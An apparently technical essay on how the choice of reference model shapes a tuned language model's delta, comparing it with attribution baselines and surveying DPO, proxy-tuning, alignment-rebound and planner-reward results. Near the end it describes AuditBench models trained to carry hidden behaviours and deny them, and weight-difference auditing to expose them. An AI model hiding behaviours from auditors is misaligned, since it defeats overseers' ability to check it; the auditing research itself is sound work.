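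Developers commonly choose the SFT checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out example answers for preference tuning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) find in *Select Before Use* that this choice often fails, because SFT trains a model to imitate answers while preference tuning needs a model that can tell good answers from bad ones. They propose measuring how well a checkpoint already matches the preference objective, which requires no extra training. Choosing the checkpoint this way raised the final model's length-adjusted win rate by up to 67.6% in relative terms. But each checkpoint was both the reference and the starting point for training, so the gain can't be credited to the reference alone.

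Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, made a more direct comparison in reinforcement learning on mathematics. A separate reward model scored likely next tokens by its log-ratio to a reference, which was either the fixed SFT model or the behavior policy, the copy of the model that had generated the current batch of answers. Switching from the SFT model to the behavior policy raised average accuracy across five benchmarks from 15.2% to 16.7% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 3.8% to 4.8% for Llama3.2-1B. Qwen improved on all five benchmarks, but Llama got slightly worse on two.

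Their explanation is that the value of an unfinished answer is defined as an average over continuations drawn from the reference, but the available samples come from the behavior policy. Every sample has a weight of 1 when the behavior policy is the reference, but with the SFT model as the reference, each sample needs a weight equal to its SFT probability divided by its behavior-policy probability. A token with an SFT probability of 0.2 and a behavior-policy probability of 0.01 has a weight of 20, while one with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.02. As training moves the model away from the SFT checkpoint, the weights become more uneven and the estimates less reliable.

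This is a good reason to use the behavior policy during training, but it concerns the quality of an estimate. The behavior policy also changes from batch to batch, so this is not a reason to subtract any particular model from the finished one when training ends.

### Recovering a training signal

The scoring tests do give a reason to prefer the reference used in training when the aim is to recover what the preference data rewarded. DPO adjusts the model until its delta against that reference agrees with the training labels, and the losses on safety and hard chat show how much scores can drop without it. RewardBench and RM-Bench use their own labels rather than those in the models' training data, so they also test whether the signal carries over to new questions.

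*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses prompts written so that each makes one of four differently styled answers the most suitable. A DPO version of Tulu 3 chose the right answer in 55.4% of pairs, compared with 62.7% for a conventional reward model from the same family.

A delta can also rank whole answers well without showing where they go wrong. Gao and colleagues point out that training on final results constrains only the total delta over an answer, so many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit equally well. They trained another reward model with the same kind of log-ratio and the same SFT reference, but applied the final result as a label at every point in the solution. With Qwen3-0.6B, this model scored 39.1 out of 100 at locating mistaken steps, compared with 25.4 for the method of Yuan and colleagues. Using the training reference was therefore not enough to make the delta on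 an individual step meaningful.

None of this shows that the signal is a separate drive in the finished model. In the harmful-answer example, we could describe the model as having either an old drive that favors harm by 100 to 1 and a new one that favors refusal by 10 to 1, or a single tendency that favors harm by 10 to 1. The scoring test uses only the two models' probabilities, which are the same under both descriptions.

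Yuan and colleagues also had their trained models solve the mathematics problems themselves. The original Llama solved 45.2%, but after DPO with the reference it solved 25.8%. Of the four training objectives they compared, DPO produced the best judge of other models' solutions but the worst solver. The objective that produced the worst judge was the only one that improved the model's own score, to 46.6%.

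The DPO model's delta was a good guide to which of several sampled solutions was correct, but calling it a drive towards correct mathematics would be misleading. The reference plus the delta is exactly the tuned model, and adding the delta to the original Llama made it solve far fewer problems. Training on pairs rewards a gap in probability between correct and incorrect solutions, and a model can widen that gap while making both less likely and moving probability to other text. The delta includes those other changes too, but comparing only finished solutions doesn't detect them.

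## The baseline problem in attribution methods

Researchers who try to explain a single prediction face a similar choice. An attribution method takes one output of a model, such as the score an image classifier gives to "killer whale", and divides it among the features of the input, such as pixels, words or the entries on a loan application. Each feature gets a credit, positive if it raised the output and negative if it lowered it. To say that a feature raised the output, we need to know what the output would have been without it. Most methods therefore compare the input with a second input, called the baseline.

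The gradient, the slope of the output at the input, doesn't need a baseline, but it can miss features that matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x would get no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Comparing the input with a baseline of 0 avoids this mistake.

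### Two rules for dividing the credit

Sundararajan and colleagues propose a method called integrated gradients, which follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients on the way. For an input x and a baseline x′, feature i gets

creditᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The integral is the average slope of f with respect to feature i along the line, and the factor in front of it is how far that feature moves. In practice, a program estimates this average from the slopes at 20 to 300 points.

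The credits add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property known as completeness:

Σ creditᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

To prove this, let g(t) be the value of f at the point a fraction t of the way from x′ to x. By the chain rule, g′(t) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ, so integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the credits. The same integral equals g(1) − g(0), so the credits sum to f(x) − f(x′) for any baseline x′.

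Baseline Shapley values use a rule from game theory for dividing a joint cost among several players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat the features as the players. They start at the baseline and switch the features to their input values one at a time. A feature's credit is the change in the output when it switches, averaged over every possible order:

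creditᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and S ranges over the sets of features that exclude i. The value v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their input values and the rest have their baseline values. The factorial fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. In each ordering, the changes in output add up to f(x) − f(x′), so completeness holds here too.

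### The product of two numbers

Let f be x₁ times x₂, and let the input be (2, 3), so the output is 6. The slope of f with respect to x₁ is x₂. On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), x₂ averages 1.5 and x₁ moves by 2, so x₁ gets a credit of 3. The other credit works the same way, and so do the other baselines:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
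| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 5 |
| (3, 3) | 9 | −1 × 3 = −3 | 0 × 2.5 = 0 | −3 |

Baseline Shapley values are the same for this function. With (1, 1) as the baseline, switching x₁ first raises the output from 1 to 2, and switching it second raises the output from 3 to 6. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of these increases, 1 and 3, which is 2.

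Depending on the baseline, x₁ appears to matter as much as x₂, to matter less, or to lower the output, just as the delta for "fine" was positive, negative or zero in the film-review example. All three rows are correct, because each compares x₁ = 2 with a different baseline value (0, 1 or 3).

The two methods can disagree even with the same baseline. At (5, 1), the cube of x₁ + x₂ is 216. Starting from (0, 0), integrated gradients credits the features with 180 and 36, and baseline Shapley values credit them with 170 and 46. When the function is the smaller of two numbers and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which limits the output, while the Shapley rule gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. (Sundararajan and Najmi discuss the same function at (5, 1) and give Shapley credits of 2.5 and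 −1.5, but both should be 0.5.)

Sundararajan and Najmi prove that integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values are each the only method that satisfies a particular list of axioms. Both lists require, for example, that a feature that doesn't affect the model's output gets no credit. The list for integrated gradients adds a rule of proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the credits must be proportional to the features' values. The list for baseline Shapley values instead adds that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature can't reduce its credit. Someone who accepts one of these lists has a reason to use the corresponding method, but both theorems take the baseline as given. The theorem in *Direct Preference Optimization* that matches each class of equivalent rewards to one model likewise takes the reference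 model as given.

A rule for dividing credit can also give different results when the same information is recorded differently. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) considers a lender that records how many of an applicant's payments were less than three months late and how many were later than that. Another lender might record the same information as the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late. In one example, the model's output is close to 0 at the baseline and close to 1 for an applicant with 40 very late payments and a high value on an unrelated feature. The Shapley credits for the late-payment features add up to about 1/2 with the first lender's records and 2/3 with the second's. Either of the second lender's two counts is enough to bring the output close to 1, so late payments get two of three equal shares. Integrated gradients gives the late-payment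 features a total of about 0.8 with either set of records.

### What counts as a missing feature

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) applies integrated gradients to an image classifier with a black image as the baseline. In a picture of a killer whale, the whale's black parts do not stand out as important. A black pixel has the same value as the baseline, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero and the pixel gets no credit, however much the classifier relies on it. A baseline of any other single color would likewise give no credit to pixels of that color. In the product example, x₂ got no credit against (3, 3) for the same reason.

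They also give a medical example. Suppose a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is zero, which would be fatal. If the baseline sets every feature to zero, blood sugar receives no attribution for the model's prediction of high risk.

Sturmfels and colleagues tried several alternative baselines, each with a drawback. The valid image farthest from the input has no pixels in common with it but still contains a lot of information about it. A blurred copy looks more like missing information, but it gives less credit to smooth areas because blurring hardly changes them. Random noise can match some pixels by chance. They also averaged the credits over many baselines drawn from the training images.

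To compare these choices, they took 1,000 correctly classified images, replaced the pixels with the most credit and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, but the test may favor a baseline that represents missing pixels the same way it does. In another test they replaced a box around the center of the credited area, and every baseline did only slightly better than randomly assigned credit, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle of the picture. They do not name a best baseline.

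We also can't choose a baseline by picking the one that gives the most sensible picture. The researchers also trained a classifier on handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner revealed the digit, and the classifier relied heavily on that corner. A simple edge detector produced a convincing outline but missed the corner, while averaging over training images found it. The researchers knew what the classifier was doing and could check it by removing the corner, but they usually have no known answer to compare with.

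### Four remedies and their assumptions

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output close to zero, so that the credits add up to the output itself and can be interpreted without reference to the baseline. They recognize that this isn't enough, because someone could make tiny changes to a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is exactly zero. If that picture were the baseline for explaining an elephant, traces of the microscope could appear in the result. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal. For object recognition they suggest a black image, though they accept that noise would also qualify. For text they use a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word.

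This remedy requires an independent idea of what no signal looks like, because the output alone doesn't determine the baseline. The product x₁x₂ is zero at (0, b) for every b, and with that baseline the credits at (2, 3) are 3 + b and 3 − b. If b is 97, x₁ gets 100 and x₂ gets −94. Someone who wants a particular division of the 6 can find a neutral baseline that produces it, much as we could build a reference that made the film reviewer seem to favor "awful". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) object to neutral baselines in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, giving the example of a cubic function that is zero at 1, 2 and 3. However, the ambiguity arises only with two or more features, and their function has just one, which gets the same credit with all three baselines.

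Expected gradients averages the credits over many baselines drawn from a distribution, usually the training data. The credits then add up to f(x) minus the average output over that distribution. Pixels of one particular color no longer get zero credit automatically, but the method assumes that the chosen data is the right population for the comparison. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this only postpones the problem, and the product example suggests that it does. Averaging over the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives credits of 2.5 and 3, while averaging over (1, 1) and (3, 3) gives −0.5 and 1.5. The choice of dataset can therefore change whether x₁ appears to have raised or lowered the output.

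Another way to use data is to fill in the missing features with values that usually occur alongside the known ones. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can give credit to a feature the model never uses. In their example, the model outputs y² and ignores x. Nearly every row of the data has x = 1 and a y of 1 or 2, but one rare row has x = 5 and y = 5. Learning that x is 5 reveals that y is 5, so x gets half of the total credit of 22.5. The same thing happened with a real model that predicted the progression of diabetes from ten features, where seven features got credit despite having no effect on the output.

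**Sets of baselines.** Liu and colleagues create baselines by starting with a default input and replacing a random selection of its features with those of the input being explained. Averaging integrated gradients over many of these baselines is meant to approximate the Shapley value. For the product at (2, 3), a default of (0, 0) produces the baselines (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3). The first has a weight of one half and the others a quarter each, so the average credits are 3 and 3. With (1, 1) as the default, they are 1.75 and 2.5. The method therefore still requires choosing a default. When the researchers removed the most credited pixels from 500 images, the effect on the classifier's accuracy was close to the effect with all-zero and average baselines.

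In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) choose a target prediction instead of a baseline image. Their default target gives every class the same probability, which they take to represent an absence of information. The method changes the image in small steps to bring the classifier's prediction closer to the target, then adds up the gradients along the route. The square roots of a prediction's probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere, and the predictions are meant to follow the shortest path on that sphere, an arc of a great circle. With two classes, the halfway point between 90/10 and 50/50 on this path is about 72/28, whereas a straight line between the probabilities would give 70/30.

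This method assumes that equal probabilities mean no information, but whether they do depends on how the classes are defined. If 100 of a classifier's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, the target assigns a 10% chance that the picture shows a dog. Many images could produce the same even prediction, and the one the program reaches depends on its step-size limits and its bias toward smooth changes. The program may stop short of the target, in which case completeness holds for the image it reached. Martino and Tschiatschek state these limitations and note that other targets, such as a tie between two chosen classes, may suit other purposes.

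The researchers' method beat ten existing ones on five of the six image classifiers they tested. The test measured how well the size of the credits matched changes in the classifier's confidence as pixels were restored. On two simpler tests, which mainly check the ranking of the pixels, a method that gradually blurs the image did best among the existing ones. The researchers suspect it benefited because those tests also blur pixels. The choice of test still affects which method looks best, six years after the experiments by Sturmfels and colleagues.

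### Different baselines as different questions

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, argues that baseline dependence is not a fault in itself. Its example is the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Each feature gets half of the credit when the baseline is (0, 0), but x₂ gets all of it when the baseline is (1, 0), because x₁ is then the same in both inputs. The two results explain different comparisons, so a method that gave the same answer for both baselines would be wrong about at least one.

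On their view, baseline dependence is an error only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present a baseline-dependent result as canonical. By the same reasoning, they hold that when two methods assign different credits, the difference is evidence about the model only if the methods share a baseline and the other choices that define the comparison.

A loan example from Sundararajan and Najmi supports this view. A rejected applicant can't become younger but may be able to finish school. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. The same effect hid the black parts of the whale, but it is useful here.

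The argument is convincing for attribution, since there seems to be no further fact about how much x₁ really contributed to the 6. But stating the baseline doesn't make the question worth asking. A hospital could openly use zero as the baseline for blood sugar and correctly report that a patient's reading of zero doesn't distinguish them from someone else with a reading of zero, but no doctor would want to know that. Sarpong and Commey seem to accept this, because they call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images. That advice makes sense only if people asking about an image usually have a particular question in mind.

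### How references differ from baselines

The two decompositions have the same form:

f(x) = f(x′) + Σ creditᵢ

log p(y) = log q(y) + delta(y)

Both are exact for every permitted comparison point, and both explain a difference. In the product example, they explain why the output is 6 rather than 0, and in the film example, why "great" has a probability of 1/2 rather than 1/8. When the two sides of the comparison match, the difference is zero, so a black pixel gets no credit against a black image, just as "Paris" had a delta of zero against the base model.

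Changing the baseline from a to b adds f(a) − f(b) to the total credit for every input, just as changing the reference adds the same correction to every tuned model's delta.

A baseline is a second input to the same model, whereas a reference is a second model run on the same text. Attribution methods therefore have to run a model on black or blended images that may be unlike anything in its training data, so its outputs on them may mean little. This problem is less serious for a delta because both models can be run on ordinary text. But a delta also includes the second model's peculiarities, such as the smallest Gemma's use of bold text in the comparison with Llama.

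Attribution also needs a rule for dividing credit among the inputs. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can assign different credits even when they use the same baseline. The delta in a prior-plus-delta decomposition is a single remainder, so the reference and the answer are enough to determine it. It corresponds to the total credit that an attribution method would divide.

We could divide a delta further by treating the log-probability of an answer as a function of the model's weights. If we take the base model's weights as the baseline and the tuned model's weights as the input, integrated gradients gives each weight a credit, and the credits add up to the delta. This requires two models with the same architecture, so it could work for a checkpoint but not for Gemma and Llama. We would also have to choose a path between the two sets of weights. A straight line passes through models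 that training never produced, and the path that training took would generally give different credits with the same total.

A tuned model was also trained from its base model through a series of earlier checkpoints, which is a reason to use one of them as the reference. Attribution baselines have no such history with the input, since a photograph of a whale, for example, was not made from a black image.

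### Which remedies carry over

In attribution methods, a baseline is neutral when the model's output there is zero. A reference distribution can't be neutral in this sense, because a log-probability of zero for every answer would give each answer a probability of 1. The closest substitute is the uniform distribution, but it depends on the tokenizer and the length of the answer.

Averaging over references is possible but achieves less. The average of a tuned model's deltas against several references equals, up to a constant, its delta against a single combined reference, so averaging amounts to choosing one more reference. This combined reference is the same weighted product that solves the training objective with several references. In the film example, the average delta for "fine" over all four references is +0.25. Leaving out the base model makes it 0, and leaving out the checkpoint instead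 makes it about +0.67. Attribution researchers can draw baselines from the model's training data, but there is no equally obvious population of language models to average over.

Liu and colleagues' mixtures don't carry over to reference distributions, because a probability distribution has no separate features to switch on and off. Choosing a target prediction doesn't help either, because a reference is already a distribution over outputs. Martino and Tschiatschek in effect replace the baseline problem with a version of the reference problem, and their default choice is the uniform distribution.

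In prior-plus-delta decompositions, as in attribution methods, a suitable reference depends on the question. An audit of DPO can use the checkpoint from just before DPO, so that the delta excludes the effects of earlier training. Similarly, an explanation of why an applicant was refused can use a baseline applicant of the same age, so that none of the difference is attributed to age.

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of what attribution studies should report, including the baseline, the definition of a feature and the sampling method. A similar checklist for deltas would include the exact reference model, whether the figures are for tokens or whole answers, how the researcher handled answer length, and any weighting of unlikely tokens. Qwen's puzzling chat scores on RewardBench, where the reference model was uncertain, show why studies should report such details.

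A description of a delta is complete only if it names its reference, as "the delta against the SFT checkpoint" does and "the tuned model's second drive" does not. A model's training history contains many checkpoints, so appealing to that history, which isn't an option for attribution baselines, doesn't by itself make one reference canonical.

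## Tests on the finished model that might favour one reference

Experiments on the finished model might single out one reference even when the model's training history can't. If a delta still works when we add it to a different model, it seems to be a separable part of the original model. If further training moves the model back toward some distribution, that distribution may still influence the model. We could also prefer the reference that leaves the simplest delta.

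### Adding a delta to another model

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, took the change that tuning had made in a small model and applied it to a larger one. At each position in a text, their program computes

combined logit = large base logit + (small tuned logit − small base logit)

and samples a token from the result. The large model's weights never change. The researchers took the delta between the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B and added it to larger Llama 2 base models. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the results in percent were:

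| Test | 70B base | 70B base plus small delta | 70B chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems solved | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic answers | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, true and informative answers | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

On average, the borrowed delta closed 88% of the gap between the base and chat models at 70B parameters, and 91% at 13B. But on arithmetic it closed only about half of the gap at 70B. Tuning the large model directly must have added something that the small model's delta doesn't contain.

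When models are converted to predict one byte at a time, a delta from one model family can be added to a model from another. Hayase and colleagues added the delta between the tuned and base versions of OLMo 2 1B to the base model of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's score on school mathematics rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, although the tuned OLMo model scored 51.9% by itself. On multiple-choice exam questions, Llama rose from 27.8% to 59.5%, while the tuned OLMo model scored 35.2%. Llama's win rate on a test of following instructions rose from 0.9% to 33.5%, the same as the tuned OLMo model's.

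This is good evidence that much of what post-training does can transfer from one base model to another. However, a part that transfers need not resemble a motive. Liu and colleagues also used the method to give GPT-3.5 knowledge of recent events. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the small model on arithmetic solutions that ended with four hash signs and the answer, and the large models then used this format in more than 99.7% of their answers.

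The same sum also has a second reading, which Liu and colleagues point out:

combined logit = small tuned logit + (large base logit − small base logit)

Now the delta is what extra size contributes, and it is added to the small tuned model. This delta also transfers in the chat experiments, where the combination beat the small chat model on almost every test. If transfer were enough to make a delta a drive, the contribution of size would be a drive too. The delta transferred less well on programming, where a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on code solved 68.9% of one set of problems within ten attempts, but only 65.7% after the researchers added the difference between the 13B and 7B base models.

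Nor does successful transfer require the base model as the reference. If we add the delta of a tuned model p against a reference q to some recipient m, the result is

p(y) m(y) / q(y), rescaled to sum to one

With a uniform q, this is the product of the two models, which favors outputs to which both assign high probability. In the film-review example, the unrelated model assigns 50% to "great" and 12.5% to "awful". Adding the tuned model's delta against the base model changes these to about 83% and 1%. The delta against the checkpoint gives 70% and 9%, and the one against the uniform distribution gives 76% and 5%. All three make the unrelated model more enthusiastic, so each would count as a successful transfer on a test for enthusiasm.

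Subtracting the small base model has a practical advantage over subtracting the uniform distribution. Suppose a large base model favors the right birthplace for a musician over a wrong one by 3 to 1, while a small model favors the wrong one by 5 to 1 both before and after tuning. The delta against the small base model doesn't change the large model's odds, so the result still favors the right birthplace. The delta against the uniform distribution includes the small model's mistake, so the result favors the wrong birthplace by 5 to 3.

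But this advantage depends on the recipient. The formula returns p when m equals q, so a delta tends to transfer best to a model that resembles its reference. Here the recipient is the large base model, which resembles the small base model. If the recipient had already been through SFT, the delta against the small base model would apply the SFT changes a second time, and the small SFT checkpoint would probably be the better reference.

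### Whether further training pulls a model back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are elastic, meaning that a base model resists changes to its distribution and a tuned model tends to return to that distribution with further training. If so, that would be a reason to choose the base model as the reference over the uniform distribution or an unrelated model.

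To test for resistance, the researchers split a fine-tuning dataset into three parts and saved a checkpoint after training on each. They collected every checkpoint's answers to new prompts, then trained later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' answers (backward) and earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' answers (forward). Backward training gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three datasets, three Llama models and three pairs of checkpoints. With Llama 2 7B and general instructions, for example, the loss between the first and last checkpoints was 0.167 backward and 0.235 forward. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 backward and 0.1721 forward.

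The average loss on a set of answers equals the entropy of their distribution plus the KL divergence from that distribution to the model, so going backward could give a lower loss simply because the earlier checkpoint's answers are more predictable. The earliest checkpoint had also already seen a third of the fine-tuning data, so the experiment didn't test a return to the base model.

To test for rebound, the researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive reviews or safe answers started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster at first, then more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. It also appeared when they used DPO for the second stage, and when they trained on negative reviews before positive ones.

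The second stage trained the models toward the opposite behavior, so a fall in the score doesn't show that they were returning to the base model. Ji and colleagues also report that the models with more positive training had worse scores at the end than the others. A simple pull toward one shared distribution would bring the scores together, but wouldn't by itself reverse their order.

In their theoretical argument, Ji and colleagues treat a model as a way of compressing data. A model trained on a large pretraining set, a smaller alignment set and a very small new set has to compress all three. Under their theorem, if the pretraining set is k times as large as the alignment set, adding new data changes the compression of the alignment set about k times as fast as that of the pretraining set. They compare this to two springs in series, where the stiffer spring stretches less.

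The theorem assumes that the three datasets are independent, that their probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, and that the model trains on all of them together. In practice, post-training comes after pretraining, and the rebound experiments used data that was the opposite of the alignment data rather than independent of it. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main limitation of the theory.

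The proof also contains an error that affects the conclusion. It replaces kx₁ + x₂ with kx₁, where x₁ and x₂ are the scaled probabilities that the pretraining and alignment sets give to a response. The omitted term is slightly larger than the result for the pretraining set. If we keep it, scale the probabilities to average 1 and call the Pareto exponent α, the changes in compression for large k are approximately

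pretraining set: −1 / (k²(α² − 1))

alignment set: +1 / (k(α² − 1))

The factor of k remains, but the signs differ. A positive sign here means better compression, because the paper's measure is a constant minus the code length, although the paper describes smaller values as better. So under the theorem's assumptions, a little new data makes the model slightly worse at compressing the pretraining set and better at compressing the alignment set. This happens because the new data gives some probability to responses that were too rare in the pretraining set. The theorem therefore doesn't predict a return to the pretraining distribution.

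*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to individual training examples and argues that the examples an aligned model predicts worst contribute most to reversion.

In a more revealing follow-up, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found rebound in both directions in newer models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad answers lost most of that misalignment within a few steps of training on good ones. The models returned to their baseline quickly, however long the first stage had lasted. That baseline was the checkpoint after a warm-up in which every model was trained to follow instructions, not the raw base model. If a model's return to a distribution is a reason to use that distribution as the reference, this result supports the warmed-up checkpoint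 at least as much as the base model.

Huang and colleagues explain rebound without any pull toward pretraining. An SFT update raises the probability of the training example's tokens and lowers the probabilities of the tokens that the model currently predicts. In the simplest case, where updates don't spread between tokens and aligned and misaligned answers start with different tokens, the effect of the lowering on alignment is proportional to

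−A Σ aᵢ² + (1 − A) Σ bᵢ²

Here A is the model's probability of giving an aligned answer. The aᵢ are its next-token probabilities given that the answer will turn out aligned, and the bᵢ are the same probabilities given that it won't. The sums are larger when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. If both sums are 0.5, the result is −0.4 for a model that is aligned 90% of the time and +0.4 for one that is aligned 10% of the time. If all aligned answers start with the same token, the first sum is 1 and the first model's result changes from −0.4 to −0.85.

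The base model doesn't appear in this formula. The training data adds a second effect, and if we train the model on its own samples, the two effects cancel on average. How a model changes under further training therefore depends on what we train it on.

To test the effect of concentration, Huang and colleagues taught models safety with four datasets, ranging from one fixed template to answers in many styles. From the same starting level, models trained on the narrower datasets lost their safety faster, even when the second stage of training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The speed at which a model returns to its pretrained behaviour therefore depends on the tuning data, so it can't be used to measure how strongly pretraining still influences the model.

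They also tested whether a model that had returned to its baseline score was the same as before. They trained models on one behavior, reversed it until the score matched the baseline, and then repeated the original training. Models that had spent longer in the first stage relearned the behavior faster, although all of them started the last stage with similar scores. Earlier tuning left a trace that didn't show in the score, and a pull toward the pretraining distribution doesn't explain that trace. The theory covers only SFT on limited data. The researchers couldn't measure its terms directly in models of this size, so they describe the experiments as consistent with the theory rather than as a direct test of it.

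A stronger test would be to train a finished model further on several unrelated datasets and track its KL divergence from each candidate reference during training. Both papers track sentiment, safety or misalignment scores instead, but two very different distributions can have the same score.

### The smallest delta

We could instead choose the reference that leaves the least to explain, as measured by the KL divergence from the tuned model to the reference. For the film reviewer and the base model, this is

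(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 1) − (1/8 × 1) − (1/8 × 2) = 0.875 bits

The divergence is 0.25 bits for both the checkpoint and the uniform distribution, and 0.125 bits for the unrelated model. Choosing the reference with the lowest divergence would therefore favour the unrelated model, although it had no part in producing the tuned model. Using the tuned model itself as the reference would reduce the divergence to zero and leave no delta.

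This criterion ignores the bits needed to describe the reference. Suppose someone sends a list of the tuned model's answers in as few bits as possible. The best code for a reference q uses −log₂ q(y) bits for answer y. The sender and receiver use the uniform distribution by default, but the sender can switch to any distribution whose four probabilities are positive multiples of 1/8. There are 35 of these, so naming one takes log₂ 35, or about 5.13 bits.

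| Reference | Bits to name it | Average bits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 2 |
| Base model | 5.13 | 2.625 |
| Checkpoint | 5.13 | 2 |
| Unrelated model | 5.13 | 1.875 |
| Tuned model | 5.13 | 1.75 |

The uniform distribution gives the shortest total description for up to 20 answers, and the tuned model itself does from 21 answers on. None of the other three references ever does. Counting the full description length therefore means the unrelated model no longer comes out best by accident, but it favours the two extremes, which put either everything or nothing into the delta.

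The same problem arises for real models. Descriptions of the reference and the delta are together enough to reconstruct the tuned model, so their combined length can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the tuned model. Both extremes come close to that minimum. The base model could tie with them if the shortest description were a program that repeats pretraining and then post-training. But that program would also produce every intermediate checkpoint, so the checkpoints would come close to tying too.

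Since the reference's weights are already available, we might count only the delta. The checkpoint saved just before the end of training would then usually score better than the base model, and its delta would contain almost nothing.

### Simplicity and the planner–reward problem

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) reaches a similar result for people. It divides a person's behaviour into a reward, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's mistakes and biases. Someone who keeps losing at chess might want to win and plan badly, or want to lose and plan well.

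Without further assumptions, any reward fits any behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behavior. Scientists usually deal with this kind of freedom by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward together, and show that some trivial pairs are among the simplest:

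- a planner that always produces the observed behavior, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward's sign reversed

Applying a planner to its reward gives the behavior, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behavior. Each trivial pair needs only a description of the behavior and a few extra lines of program, so it is nearly as simple as a fitting pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward barely changes the length of the program. We therefore can't reliably use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

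Two of the trivial pairs correspond to the extremes in the film example. If the tuned model is its own reference, the reward is zero, as with the planner that always produces the observed behavior. If the reference is the uniform distribution, the reward contains everything specific to the model.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any division people would find reasonable is more complex than the trivial ones. Such a division has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate, and why it affects what they will pay for wine less.

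One reply is that this shows only that human behavior is complex. The shortest program for a person's behavior might itself use a reasonable planner and reward, and the trivial pairs would then be slightly longer because they have to contain that program. Another part of the reply is that a similar argument would produce trivial divisions between laws and starting conditions in physics. This is a fair objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't affect the proof about the trivial pairs. Any advantage for the reasonable pair could also be just a few lines of program, which might disappear in another programming language.

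The theorem assumes that we know everything about how a person behaves but nothing about how their brain produces that behavior. With open models, researchers can also examine the weights.

### Simple changes in the weights

In 2026, researchers tested whether fine-tuning leaves a simple change in a model's weights. They used the models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret political loyalties. The developers had trained these models not to confess to the behaviors.

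*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes the method. The researchers subtract the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one, then use singular value decomposition to split each resulting matrix into separate directions, ordered by strength. If s is the strength of a single direction, its effect on internal activations x is

change = s u (v · x)

where v is the pattern that the direction responds to and u is what it adds. A single direction therefore always adds the same thing, in an amount that depends on how well the activations match one pattern. For a model with one hidden behavior, most of the matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength, so strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would give about 1.2.

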